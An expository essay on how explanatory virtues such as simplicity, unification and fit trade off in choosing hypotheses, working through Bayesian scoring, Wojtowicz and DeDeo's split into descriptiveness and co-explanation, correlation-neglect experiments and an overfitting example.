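# How explanatory virtues trade off when hypotheses are chosen and revised

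## What explanatory virtues are and why they conflict

An explanatory virtue is a feature that counts in favour of a hypothesis as an explanation. Simplicity is the best-known example, and most lists also include agreement with the facts, breadth and fit with existing knowledge. A hypothesis here means any candidate explanation, in science or everyday life, that assigns probabilities to what people might observe. Philosophers have recommended simplicity since Aristotle, and statisticians and psychologists now study the virtues too. The virtues often favour different hypotheses, so choosing one requires deciding how much of one virtue to give up for another.

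Suppose a colleague stays away from the office from Monday to Friday without telling anyone why. She might have flu, heavy traffic might have kept her from getting in each morning, the firm might have dismissed her, or she might have both flu and food poisoning. Traffic is the most ordinary of these explanations, but a jam on Monday does not make a jam on Tuesday any likelier, so five absences in a row would be five separate pieces of bad luck. Flu explains all five absences with one cause. Dismissal fits the facts better still, since a dismissed employee is certain to be missing every day, but it is less plausible than flu because the colleague was doing well and her firm hardly ever dismisses anyone. Adding food poisoning to flu makes a full week away more likely than flu alone does, but it assumes a second illness of which nobody has seen any sign.

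### Inference to the best explanation

Most people would settle on flu. Philosophers call this way of reasoning inference to the best explanation, because it infers the hypothesis that would best explain the facts. Harman (1965), in *The Inference to the Best Explanation*, introduced the name and found the pattern almost everywhere. A detective who decides that the butler did it has judged that no other account of all the facts is plausible or simple enough. Someone who trusts a witness infers that the witness speaks from belief, and holds that belief because the events took place. The trust breaks down if the witness turns out to have a lot to gain from the story. Harman treated even plain generalisation as a special case. Going from "all the observed cases are like this" to "all cases are like this" is reasonable when the general claim explains the sample better than, say, the claim that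 somebody has rigged it. Harman mentioned simplicity, plausibility, how much a hypothesis explains and how far it avoids being ad hoc (made up to fit the case) as things that make one explanation better than another, but did not develop the point.

Harman's rule improves on earlier accounts by comparing rival hypotheses. On the hypothetico-deductive account, evidence supports a hypothesis whenever one can deduce the evidence from it, given some background assumptions. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, applies this account to the fact that nothing burns in a vacuum. If burning is combination with oxygen, a flame in a vacuum must go out. If burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, the flame must also go out, because there is no air to receive it. The hypothetico-deductive account therefore counts the fact as support for both theories and cannot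 rank them. It also cannot exclude a theory with an arbitrary extra claim added, since the enlarged theory still implies everything that the original implied. Harman's rule can exclude the enlarged theory because it is less simple and more ad hoc. Without such virtues, agreement with the facts would leave far too many hypotheses to choose from.

Harman's rule is still too generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) includes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's well-known objection that the best explanation anyone has thought of may only be the best of a bad lot. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, therefore limited the rule to competing explanations and required the winner to be good enough, though how good is enough remained open.

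Lipton also distinguished two senses of "best". The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true, while the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely but not at all lovely. If "best" meant likeliest, the rule would be nearly empty, because a theory of inference is meant to explain how people judge what is likely. Lipton therefore took "best" to mean loveliest, and held that scientists use the understanding a hypothesis would provide as a guide to its truth. Lipton counted scope, precision, the description of a mechanism, unification and simplicity among the features that make an explanation lovely.

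In one of Lipton's cases, the nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis investigated childbed fever in a hospital with two maternity wards. Nearly all the women who fell ill were in one ward. Epidemic influences on the district could not explain this difference, but it could be explained by medical students coming straight from autopsies to examine women only in that ward. When Semmelweis had the students disinfect their hands, the fever declined, so the same hypothesis now explained a second contrast, between the periods before and after disinfection.

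A critic can describe this success without mentioning explanation. Semmelweis looked for a factor present where the disease occurred and absent where it did not, a standard method for finding causes. Lipton replied that the match between lovely and likely hypotheses needs explaining, and that scientists' use of loveliness as a guide explains it well. This reply is another inference to the best explanation, so it will not persuade anyone who distrusts such inferences. It also concerns only how scientists form their judgements. Lipton granted that the model gives no reason to think that the loveliest hypothesis tends to be true.

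### Kuhn's five criteria and two difficulties

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, came to the virtues from the history of scientific revolutions. Critics had accused him of turning the choice between theories into mob psychology. In reply, Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, named five criteria that scientists share:

- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
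- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories about related matters.
- Scope: its consequences reach well beyond the observations that it was meant to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated and confused.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relations among familiar ones.

Kuhn accepted all of these criteria, but scientists have trouble applying them, partly because each is imprecise. Simplicity, for example, can be judged in different ways when comparing Copernicus's astronomy, which put the sun at the centre, with Ptolemy's, which put the earth there. Predicting where Mars would be on a given night took about as much calculation in either system. But to explain only the broad features of planetary motion, such as the way planets sometimes appear to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle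 per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Copernicus's system was therefore simpler in a sense that mattered greatly to Kepler and Galileo, but not in the sense most natural to working astronomers, whose job was to compute positions.

The criteria also conflict with one another. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because a stationary earth was part of the physics that explained how stones fall and why water pumps work. Accuracy did not favour Copernicus, whose system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Kepler must therefore have had other reasons for working on it. Even when accuracy is the only criterion, each of two theories can be more accurate about different facts. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which phlogiston chemists had hardly tried to explain, while the phlogiston theory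 could account for the fact that metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which facts mattered more, and Kuhn held that they could disagree about this without anyone breaking a rule.

Imprecision may be the lesser problem. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that one can always split an ambiguous criterion. "Simplicity" in the Copernican case becomes two clear criteria, economy of mathematics and ease of calculation. But the split leaves more criteria to weigh than before, so the ambiguity turns into a problem of weighting. Okasha also clarifies what Kuhn meant by saying that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing theories. Kuhn thought that there were too many acceptable ones. Any sensible procedure must prefer a theory that wins on all five criteria, and that requirement excludes some procedures, but a great many survive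 it, each with different weights. (Whether any procedure would survive stricter requirements is a question that Okasha takes to the mathematics of voting.)

Philosophers disagree about how many explanatory virtues there are. *Systematizing the theoretical virtues* (Keas 2017) lists twelve in four classes: evidential, coherential, aesthetic and diachronic. Diachronic virtues, such as fruitfulness, show only with time. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024) starts from the same four classes and adds a fifth, coverage. Philosophers also use the same term for different virtues. Kuhn used "simplicity" to mean the ordering of scattered phenomena, which is close to what Lipton and Keas call unification. Lipton and Keas both list simplicity separately, so two people who praise a theory as simple may mean quite different things.

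### Bayes' rule and the single score

Probability theory offers what looks like a way out. Bayes' rule is a theorem about how evidence bears on a hypothesis. It involves the prior, which is the probability of the hypothesis before one takes the evidence into account; the likelihood, which is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence; and the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. In words, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

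P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". The divisor P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, is the same for every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

The missing colleague illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose flu alone has a prior of 1 in 64 in any given week and keeps a sufferer at home for all five days a quarter of the time. Traffic heavy enough to matter occurs every other week, but it keeps her at home on only 1 day in 16, independently each day, so the chance that it does so five days running is (1/16)⁵. The table also gives the product of each prior and likelihood as a base-2 logarithm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a hypothesis's score is its log-prior plus its log-likelihood. Scores are measured in bits, and a hypothesis that leads its rival by one bit is twice as probable.

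| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of five days' absence | Score in bits | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu alone | 1/64 | 1/4 | −6 − 2 = −8 | 78% |
| Dismissal | 1/1,024 | 1 | −10 − 0 = −10 | 20% |
| Flu and food poisoning | 1/4,096 | 1/2 | −12 − 1 = −13 | 2% |
| Heavy traffic | 1/2 | 1/1,048,576 | −1 − 20 = −21 | 0.01% |

These posteriors hold only if nothing else could have kept her away. Flu has the highest posterior, although traffic has the highest prior and dismissal has the highest likelihood. Flu is four times as probable as dismissal, a difference of two bits. As Okasha remarks, a Bayesian therefore also has two criteria that can conflict. Unlike Kuhn's criteria, however, these are weighted in a fixed way, since one bit of prior counts exactly as much as one bit of likelihood.

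People cite five or even twelve virtues to defend their hypotheses, but a reasoner who wants the most probable hypothesis need only maximise one quantity, the posterior probability given by Bayes' rule. *From Probability to Consilience* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2020) starts from this apparent conflict. If the posterior already includes everything that bears on belief, it is hard to see why simplicity or scope should also matter.

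A preference for simplicity is easy to confuse with a judgment about probability. In *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes an experiment about a woman named Cheryl, who has nausea, weight gain and fatigue. Pregnancy would explain all three symptoms, as would a combination of a stomach virus, a lapse in exercise and mononucleosis. Participants strongly preferred pregnancy. This might show a preference for simplicity, but it might equally show an understanding of probability, since three independent and uncommon conditions rarely occur together.

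Wojtowicz and DeDeo resolve the conflict by treating the virtues as parts of the Bayesian score, which they divide into four terms. Dellsén sees explanatory reasoning as a way to approximate probabilities that people cannot calculate directly. The philosopher Igor Douven has defended a bolder view, in which good explanations get a bonus on top of the probability Bayes' rule assigns. Van Fraassen objected that such a bonus is either redundant or irrational, since a reasoner who departs from Bayes' rule can accept a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Douven and others answered with simulations in which a rule with a bonus gave high probability to the true hypothesis sooner than Bayes' rule did. Lombrozo's account of these results suggests why both sides can be right. Bayes' rule minimises average inaccuracy over the long run, but a different rule can do better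 for someone who mainly wants to be roughly right soon. The choice of rule can therefore depend on the reasoner's goals, but this does not show that good explanations are true more often than their posterior probabilities imply.

However, Bayes' rule has its own gap, because it doesn't determine the priors. The prior of 1 in 1,024 for dismissal, for example, came from a judgement about the firm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainstream Bayesians accept any set of priors that obeys the axioms of probability. Nothing in the rule requires a simple hypothesis to have a higher prior than a complicated one, so anyone who thinks it should needs a further argument.

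### Generating, selecting and revising

The table compares existing hypotheses. Wojtowicz and DeDeo call this task selection and distinguish it from generation and re-evaluation. In selection, the observations and the candidate hypotheses both stay fixed. In generation, the observations stay fixed while the reasoner looks for new candidates. In re-evaluation, the candidates stay fixed while new observations arrive.

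Much confusion about explanatory reasoning comes from failing to distinguish generating hypotheses from selecting them. The American philosopher Charles Peirce, who coined the term "abduction", argued roughly that if a hypothesis would make a surprising fact unsurprising, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Dellsén notes that most scholars now read this as an account of how people come up with hypotheses. It would not work as a rule for accepting them, since many incompatible hypotheses can remove the same surprise. Carl Hempel, a leading defender of the hypothetico-deductive account, thought that there could be no rules for generating hypotheses and that scientists may guess freely. Yet nobody can examine every possible guess, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that virtues such as simplicity help people dismiss whole classes of hypotheses before considering them individually.

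Even a flawless choice among the available hypotheses can go wrong if a better one was never considered, which is van Fraassen's problem of the bad lot. Suppose that someone remembers, late on Friday, that the colleague often takes holidays at this time of year, and that a holiday has a prior of 1 in 32 and a one-in-two chance of lasting all week. Its score is −6 bits, which makes it four times as probable as flu. Comparing the original four candidates more carefully would not have found it.

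Re-evaluating the hypotheses only requires adding the log probability of the new evidence to each score. On Monday the colleague's name is missing from the staff directory. Suppose this happens half the time after a dismissal and 1 time in 1,024 otherwise, regardless of how long the person has been away. Dismissal loses one bit and falls to −11, while the holiday and flu each lose ten and fall to −16 and −18. Dismissal now leads the holiday by 32 to 1, although it was well behind on Friday. Someone attached to the flu hypothesis could still suggest that a clerk deleted the name by mistake. That goes beyond re-evaluation because it introduces a new hypothesis, flu together with a clerical error, whose prior is lower than that of flu alone.

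## Dividing one probability score into separate virtues

At the end of the week, flu scored −8 bits, with −6 from its prior and −2 from its likelihood. Wojtowicz and DeDeo split the likelihood into descriptiveness, which measures how well a hypothesis predicts each fact alone, and co-explanation, which measures how much better it predicts the facts together than you would expect from those separate predictions. They split the prior into theoretical values, which are general features of a hypothesis such as simplicity, and a contextual prior, which covers what the reasoner knows about the domain.

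In the Mindscape podcast interview *Simon DeDeo on How Explanations Work and Why They Sometimes Fail*, DeDeo illustrated the first split with a student who is taking French and neuroscience. The student may happen to like both subjects, so each interest accounts for one course. Or the student may be majoring in linguistics, which connects the two choices. For DeDeo, only the linguistics hypothesis has co-explanation.

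### From Bayes' rule to four terms

In logarithms, Bayes' rule reads

log P(H | E) = log P(H) + log P(E | H) − log P(E)

Now let the evidence E consist of n separate facts, x₁ to xₙ. If the hypothesis made these facts independent of one another, the likelihood would be the product of their separate probabilities. Multiplying and dividing the true likelihood by that product leaves it unchanged, and in logarithms this gives

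log P(E | H) = Σ log P(xᵢ | H) + log [P(E | H) / Π P(xᵢ | H)]

where Σ adds over the facts and Π multiplies over them. The first term on the right is descriptiveness and the second is co-explanation. Co-explanation is positive if the hypothesis makes the facts likelier together than they would be if independent, zero if it makes them independent, and negative if it makes them unlikely to occur together.

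The last step concerns the prior. Wojtowicz and DeDeo write it as a product of factors T₁(H), T₂(H) and so on, one for each theoretical value, and a factor π(H) for the context. The whole score is then

log P(H | E) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + Σ log Tⱼ(H) + log π(H) + constant

The constant contains −log P(E) and drops out of any comparison.

Splitting the likelihood is arithmetic, so it works for any hypothesis that assigns probabilities to the facts. The split of the prior is a proposal, because probability theory doesn't determine how much of the low prior for "flu and food poisoning" comes from a general preference for fewer causes and how much from knowing that food poisoning is rare. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopted the formulas to assess explanations of how neural networks work, but they too had to choose among several measures of simplicity.

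The example of the missing colleague illustrates how the likelihood splits into descriptiveness and co-explanation. Suppose that flu keeps a sufferer at home on any given day half the time. Five absences then have a descriptiveness of −5 bits, and since the log-likelihood is −2, co-explanation must be +3. Traffic has −20 bits of descriptiveness and no co-explanation. Dismissal scores zero on both if it makes every absence certain, because Monday's absence then cannot make Tuesday's any likelier. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note this special case. A hypothesis can only co-explain facts that it allows to vary. The zero for co-explanation may look odd, because one dismissal accounts for the whole week, and Hattersley, Orchinik and colleagues (2023) even use a dismissed colleague as their example of co-explanation in *Individual Preferences for descriptiveness and co-explanation in evaluating explanations*.

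### Two diseases with the same likelihood

Hattersley and colleagues also describe two diseases. One has common symptoms that rarely occur together, and the other has uncommon symptoms that tend to occur together. The following calculation uses invented probabilities for a patient who has both symptom A and symptom B.

| | Disease X | Disease Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability of B | 0.5 | 0.2 |
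| Probability of both | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Descriptiveness | log₂(0.5 × 0.5) = −2.00 | log₂(0.2 × 0.2) = −4.64 |
| Co-explanation | log₂(0.1 / 0.25) = −1.32 | log₂(0.1 / 0.04) = +1.32 |
| Log-likelihood | −3.32 | −3.32 |

Half of all X patients have symptom B, but only a fifth of those with symptom A do. Among Y patients, a fifth have B overall, but half of those with A do. X predicts each symptom better on its own, while Y patients have both symptoms more often than the separate rates for Y would suggest. These two differences cancel exactly, so if the diseases are equally common, a patient with both symptoms is equally likely to have either.

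Descriptiveness and co-explanation add up to the log-likelihood, so between any two hypotheses with the same likelihood, a gain on one virtue means an equal loss on the other. Hattersley and colleagues used this fact to set the two virtues against each other in an experiment on diagnosis. When likelihoods differ, one hypothesis can score higher on one virtue without scoring lower on the other. For example, a disease Z that caused each symptom half the time and both of them 40% of the time would equal X on descriptiveness, at −2 bits, and beat it on co-explanation, at +0.68 bits. Given equal priors, Z would be four times as probable as X or Y.

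### Power, unification and precision

Descriptiveness and co-explanation depend on the facts observed. Wojtowicz and DeDeo pair each with a theoretical value that one can work out before seeing any facts, by asking what score the hypothesis would get on average if it were true. Power is the expected descriptiveness, and unification is the expected co-explanation. Their sum is precision, the expected log-likelihood:

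- Power = E[Σ log P(xᵢ | H)]
- Unification = E[log (P(x | H) / Π P(xᵢ | H))]
- Precision = E[log P(x | H)]

E[ ] is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that H assigns them. Precision is the negative of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Its highest value is zero, for a hypothesis that predicts a single outcome with certainty, and it falls as the hypothesis spreads its probability more widely. Unification is never below zero.

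For the two diseases, the average has to include patients who lack one or both symptoms. Disease X gives probability 0.1 to both symptoms, 0.4 to A alone, 0.4 to B alone and 0.1 to neither. Disease Y gives 0.1 to both, 0.1 to A alone, 0.1 to B alone and 0.7 to neither.

| Expected value in bits | Disease X | Disease Y |
|---|---|---|
| Power | −2.00 | −1.44 |
| Unification | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Precision | −1.72 | −1.36 |

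Both rankings are reversed for the actual patient. Y has more power on average because it predicts, usually correctly, that a sufferer will lack any given symptom, but this patient has both. X has more unification on average because one symptom is a good sign that the other is absent, but this patient is an exception to that pattern. So a hypothesis that connects the facts well on average may connect the facts of a particular case badly.

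Whether power is a good thing depends on the situation. A powerful hypothesis makes definite predictions, so it is easier to refute and easier to learn from experience. But the world may be less predictable than the hypothesis implies, and someone who knows little may reasonably prefer a hypothesis that leaves more possibilities open. The physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy recommends the least precise hypothesis consistent with what one knows, because it assumes the least.

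Unification has similar advantages and a similar drawback. It gives an investigator more to test, because predicted patterns can fail just as single predictions can. Ten observable features allow ten single predictions and 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs. The drawback is that a hypothesis loses probability when the pattern it predicts is absent. Suppose a doctor expects the pattern of disease X in patients whose symptoms in fact occur independently, each half the time. The doctor's log-likelihood will average −2.32 bits per patient, against −2 for a colleague who expects no connection. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, the colleague's will typically be about nine times as probable as the doctor's after ten patients.

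A precise hypothesis that turns out to be right already gains probability through its likelihood when the evidence comes in. None of this shows that precision should also raise its prior. Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, similarly argued that a preference for unifying theories need not be built into their priors. Someone who also gives unifying theories higher priors needs a separate reason to think that the world is unified.

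### Why Bayes' rule weights the terms equally

Bayes' rule adds the four terms, giving each a weight of 1. Wojtowicz and DeDeo treat this as the norm and suggest that characteristic errors in reasoning come from weighting the terms differently.

| Weight on descriptiveness | Weight on co-explanation | Score of X | Score of Y | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3.32 | −3.32 | neither |
| 1 | 2 | −4.64 | −2.00 | Y, by a factor of 6.25 |
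| 2 | 1 | −5.32 | −7.97 | X, by a factor of 6.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −2.00 | −4.64 | X, by a factor of 6.25 |

The last row describes someone who treats related facts as independent, an error that economists call correlation neglect. It often does little harm. For example, the average of a student's grades ignores any connections between them but is still a useful summary. Giving too much weight to co-explanation can instead lead people to overgeneralise, forcing every case into one pattern when some are exceptions.

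Using the wrong weights leads to worse decisions. In a clinic where X and Y are equally common, half the patients with both symptoms have Y. A doctor who doubles the weight on co-explanation will put the probability of Y at 86% and will consider 86 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the patient has Y, although such tickets are worth 50 pence on average.

In *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, Pettigrew (2021) gives a general argument of this kind against Douven's bonus for good explanations. In one example, an urn holds three balls, either two violet and one green or two green and one violet, with equal priors. After someone draws a violet ball, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the urn is mostly violet. Douven's rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, adds a fixed bonus to the hypothesis that best explains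 the draw, and then rescales. A bonus of 1/6 raises the probability that the urn is mostly violet to 3/4.

In response to van Fraassen's betting objection, Douven argued that a guaranteed loss requires a very particular series of bets, which may never come up, and that the rule's other merits might make up for it. Pettigrew answers with a theorem by Brown that covers any decision a person might face after receiving the evidence. Judged by the person's own prior, choices based on Bayes' rule have an expected value at least as high as choices based on any other rule, and strictly higher if the other rule might lead to a different choice. Changing the weights also departs from Bayes' rule, so the theorem applies to it too.

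The speed of Douven's rule in simulations does not overturn this result, because speed alone is a poor test. Pettigrew imagines a rule that leaves probabilities unchanged until the tenth draw from a ten-ball urn, then assigns certainty to the hypothesis that the urn has exactly the same mixture as those ten draws. This rule either finds the truth at the tenth draw or never finds it. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, still regard rules that give explanation a role of its own as serious competitors, both as accounts of how people reason and of how they should. Brown's theorem leaves some room for such rules because its standard for evaluating every rule is the person's initial prior, which may be badly wrong.

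Statisticians meet this problem whenever none of their hypotheses is true. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews methods that raise the likelihood to a power w, usually below 1, before combining it with the prior. On a log scale, w is the weight given to the evidence. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that w = 1 makes the best use of the data if the true process is among the hypotheses, but that a smaller w can protect against error in small and moderate samples if it is not. More data usually removes the influence of a bad prior, but Jewson notes that it generally doesn't fix a misspecified likelihood.

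If w were one half, flu's lead over heavy traffic in the original table would shrink from 13 bits to 4. X and Y would still be tied, because w multiplies descriptiveness and co-explanation equally. These methods change how much the evidence counts relative to the prior, but not how much descriptiveness counts relative to co-explanation.

The norm is much weaker for the theoretical values. A weight of 1 on simplicity has no definite meaning until someone sets the penalty, in bits, for each extra cause. A penalty of two bits per cause with a weight of 1 gives the same scores as a penalty of one bit with a weight of 2. Anyone who says that a person overvalues simplicity must therefore first defend a particular prior. In the Mindscape interview, DeDeo said that descriptiveness and co-explanation should have equal weight, but that he and Wojtowicz had no ideal weighting for the theoretical values.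 He called the account a psychological theory.

### The choice of variables

The division also depends on how people describe the facts. If "away all week" counts as one fact instead of five, flu has a descriptiveness of −2 bits and no co-explanation, though its likelihood hasn't changed.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo recognise this dependence and illustrate it with a disease that usually combines high temperature with low blood oxygenation. If doctors record the two measurements separately, the disease co-explains them. If the doctors used temperature minus oxygenation instead, they say, the disease would become more descriptive and less co-explanatory, while the total of the two scores would stay the same. This is right only if the doctors record a suitable second quantity alongside the difference. If both measurements have the same spread, their difference is uncorrelated with their sum, so recording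 the difference and the sum removes the linear connection. Recording the difference and oxygenation would make the connection stronger.

For an exact check using diseases X and Y, suppose a clinic records whether the patient has symptom A and whether symptoms A and B agree, meaning that both are present or both are absent. These records contain the same information as separate records of A and B, since we can work out B from them. The patient with both symptoms now counts as "A present, symptoms agree". The probability of agreement is 0.2 under disease X and 0.8 under disease Y.

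| | Disease X | Disease Y |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | log₂(0.5 × 0.2) = −3.32 | log₂(0.2 × 0.8) = −2.64 |
| Co-explanation | log₂(0.1 / 0.1) = 0 | log₂(0.1 / 0.16) = −0.68 |
| Log-likelihood | −3.32 | −3.32 |

Under the new records, Y is the more descriptive hypothesis and X is the more co-explanatory one. Doubling the weight on co-explanation now favours X by a factor of 1.6, whereas it favoured Y by a factor of 6.25 under the old records.

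This example generalizes. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) uses a construction that Darmois published in 1952 to show that one can combine any two variables into a new variable that is independent of the first. A suitable choice of variables can therefore remove a hypothesis's co-explanation altogether.

This gives a reason for equal weights that doesn't rely on bets. If descriptiveness and co-explanation have the same weight, only their sum matters, and redescribing the facts without losing information doesn't change the ranking of the hypotheses. With unequal weights, two people who share the same evidence, hypotheses and priors can reach opposite conclusions because they record the evidence differently. This dependence on how evidence is recorded also makes the psychological theory harder to test. Before concluding that people overvalue co-explanation,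 a researcher has to know which variables those people have in mind, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo list what determines those variables as an open question.

### Known and unknown parameters

Even with the variables fixed, co-explanation depends on how fully the hypothesis is specified. For example, if a coin is fair, the probability of two heads in two tosses is 1/4, which gives a descriptiveness of −2 bits and a co-explanation of zero. Co-explanation is also zero for any other known bias, because the tosses are independent once the bias is known. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the probability of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9.

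If the coin's bias p is unknown and every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, each toss taken alone still has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. But the probability of two heads is the average of p² over all values of p, which is 1/3. Statisticians call such an average a marginal likelihood. Descriptiveness is again −2 bits, but co-explanation is log₂(4/3), or about +0.42 bits. For ten heads in a row, the probability is 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin, and co-explanation is about +6.5 bits.

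The first head is evidence that the coin favours heads, so it raises the probability of a second head from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the tosses have no physical link. Once the bias is known, the first toss gives no further information about the second. Each hypothesis that specifies the bias therefore has zero co-explanation, but the hypothesis that averages over them has a positive amount.

The same difficulty arises in DeDeo's student example. Suppose that linguistics majors take French half the time and neuroscience half the time, independently. Given that the student is a linguistics major, the two courses have no co-explanation. It appears only under a broader hypothesis that leaves the major open, because the major is a common cause that links the courses only while it is unknown. Suppose one student in ten majors in linguistics, and each of the others has a 5% chance of taking each course,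 again independently. Taking both is then about three times as likely as it would be if the courses were unrelated, which is a co-explanation of 1.6 bits.

Filling in a parameter can also raise the likelihood. If someone sees two heads and then declares that the coin always lands heads, their hypothesis gives the tosses a probability of 1, compared with 1/3 for the coin of unknown bias. Co-explanation falls to zero, and descriptiveness rises from −2 bits to zero, its maximum. They chose that value of the bias based on the tosses, and before the first toss it was only one possibility among many.

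## How fitting the facts can go too far

The hypothesis that a coin always lands heads, adopted after two heads, has perfect descriptiveness but is unlikely to hold for the next ten tosses. Descriptiveness measures how well a hypothesis fits each fact separately, so it doesn't account for whether the facts repeat one another, and people who rely on it can count the same evidence twice. It also doesn't account for whether anyone adjusted the hypothesis to fit the facts, so they can mistake chance features of the data for lasting ones.

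### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose three newspapers report that a minister is about to resign, and all three copied the story from one press agency. The agency would run such a story half the time if the minister were about to resign, and one time in eight if not. The scores, in bits, are:

| | About to resign | Staying | Lead of "about to resign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −3 | −9 | 6 |
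| Co-explanation | +2 | +6 | −4 |
| Log-likelihood | −1 | −3 | 2 |

Three copies of a report are no stronger evidence than one, so a reader who starts with even odds should put the probability of a resignation at 80%. A reader who counts only descriptiveness will put it at 98%, an error called correlation neglect. Co-explanation is positive under both hypotheses, because copying makes the reports agree whether or not the story is true, and including it brings the probability back down to 80%.

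Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people correct for overlap between estimates when they know exactly how it arises. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container (10 in one task) and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates. Another saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C, and A with D. Because this group knew A's estimate, they could work out the other three, so both groups had the same information.

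| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent messages | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7.75 |
| Overlapping messages | 12 | 10.5 | 11 | 6 | 9.875 |

The best estimate from this information is 7.75. Anyone who averages the overlapping messages gives A's estimate 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%, and answers 9.875. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second, so the mistake happened to bring people closer to the truth in this task. In a task with 10,000 items, A's estimate was far too low, and the median fell from 7,232 in the first group to 6,200 in the second. Such errors cancel out over many tasks, since A's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but each answer is still pulled too far toward A's estimate.

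The groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, and people with overlapping messages earned about €2.70 less each, almost half of what participants earned on average for accuracy. Enke and Zimmermann also scored each person from 0, for using the information correctly, to 1, for treating the overlapping messages as independent. In an appendix, they report a median score of 0.68 among the 47 people with overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 with independent ones. Most people with overlapping messages scored near 0 or 1. Tripling the payment in two further groups made people take longer but barely changed the median for overlapping messages, which was 0.65.

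The neglect disappeared when there were only two computers and one average, but that version was very easy because the average was itself the right answer. In another two-computer version, participants could still have copied the same average, but they also saw two further messages that added no information, and neglect rose by about a third of the scale. Neglect fell by a quarter of the scale when people alternated between overlapping and independent messages, which drew their attention to the difference. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people can do the arithmetic but often fail to notice that they need it. This fits poorly with the idea that each person gives co-explanation a fixed weight, since such a weight should not depend on how many redundant messages someone receives.

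### Fitting noise

People can also give descriptiveness too much weight when the facts are independent. Suppose a gardener measures a seedling at the end of each week and records heights of 11, 19, 31, 39 and 51 millimetres. The seedling really grows 10 mm a week, and each reading is off by 1 mm. The gardener considers polynomials as formulas for the height. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, with two adjustable numbers, or parameters. Each further degree adds a higher power of time and one more parameter.

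The best-fitting line is 0.2 + 10 × week, which misses the readings by up to 1.2 mm. A degree-4 polynomial has five parameters, so it can pass through all five readings exactly. For week 6, however, the line predicts a seedling of 60.2 mm and the degree-4 curve predicts 91 mm. For week 7, the curve predicts 199 mm.

This is overfitting, because the curve follows the measurement errors as closely as it follows the growth. If those errors are independent, any particular curve has zero co-explanation, as a coin of known bias does, so the degree-4 curve's better fit is entirely a gain in descriptiveness. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a cycle in which people look for the facts their hypothesis explains worst and revise it to fit them. Each revision can raise descriptiveness while making the hypothesis less simple or less unified.

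Statisticians analyse the problem by imagining that the gardener repeats the whole exercise many times, with fresh errors each time. Bias is the difference between the average forecast and the truth. Variance measures how much the forecasts differ from one repetition to the next. For a forecast of the seedling's true height,

expected squared error = bias² + variance

If the errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the forecasts for week 6 have these values:

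| Degree | Parameters | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant height) | 1 | 900 | 0.2 | 900.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 251 | 251 |

A constant underfits because it cannot describe growth. From degree 1 upwards the bias is zero, and each extra parameter only makes the forecast more sensitive to errors. If the gardener had read 30 mm instead of 31 mm in week 3, the line's forecast for week 6 would have changed by 0.2 mm and the degree-4 curve's by 10 mm.

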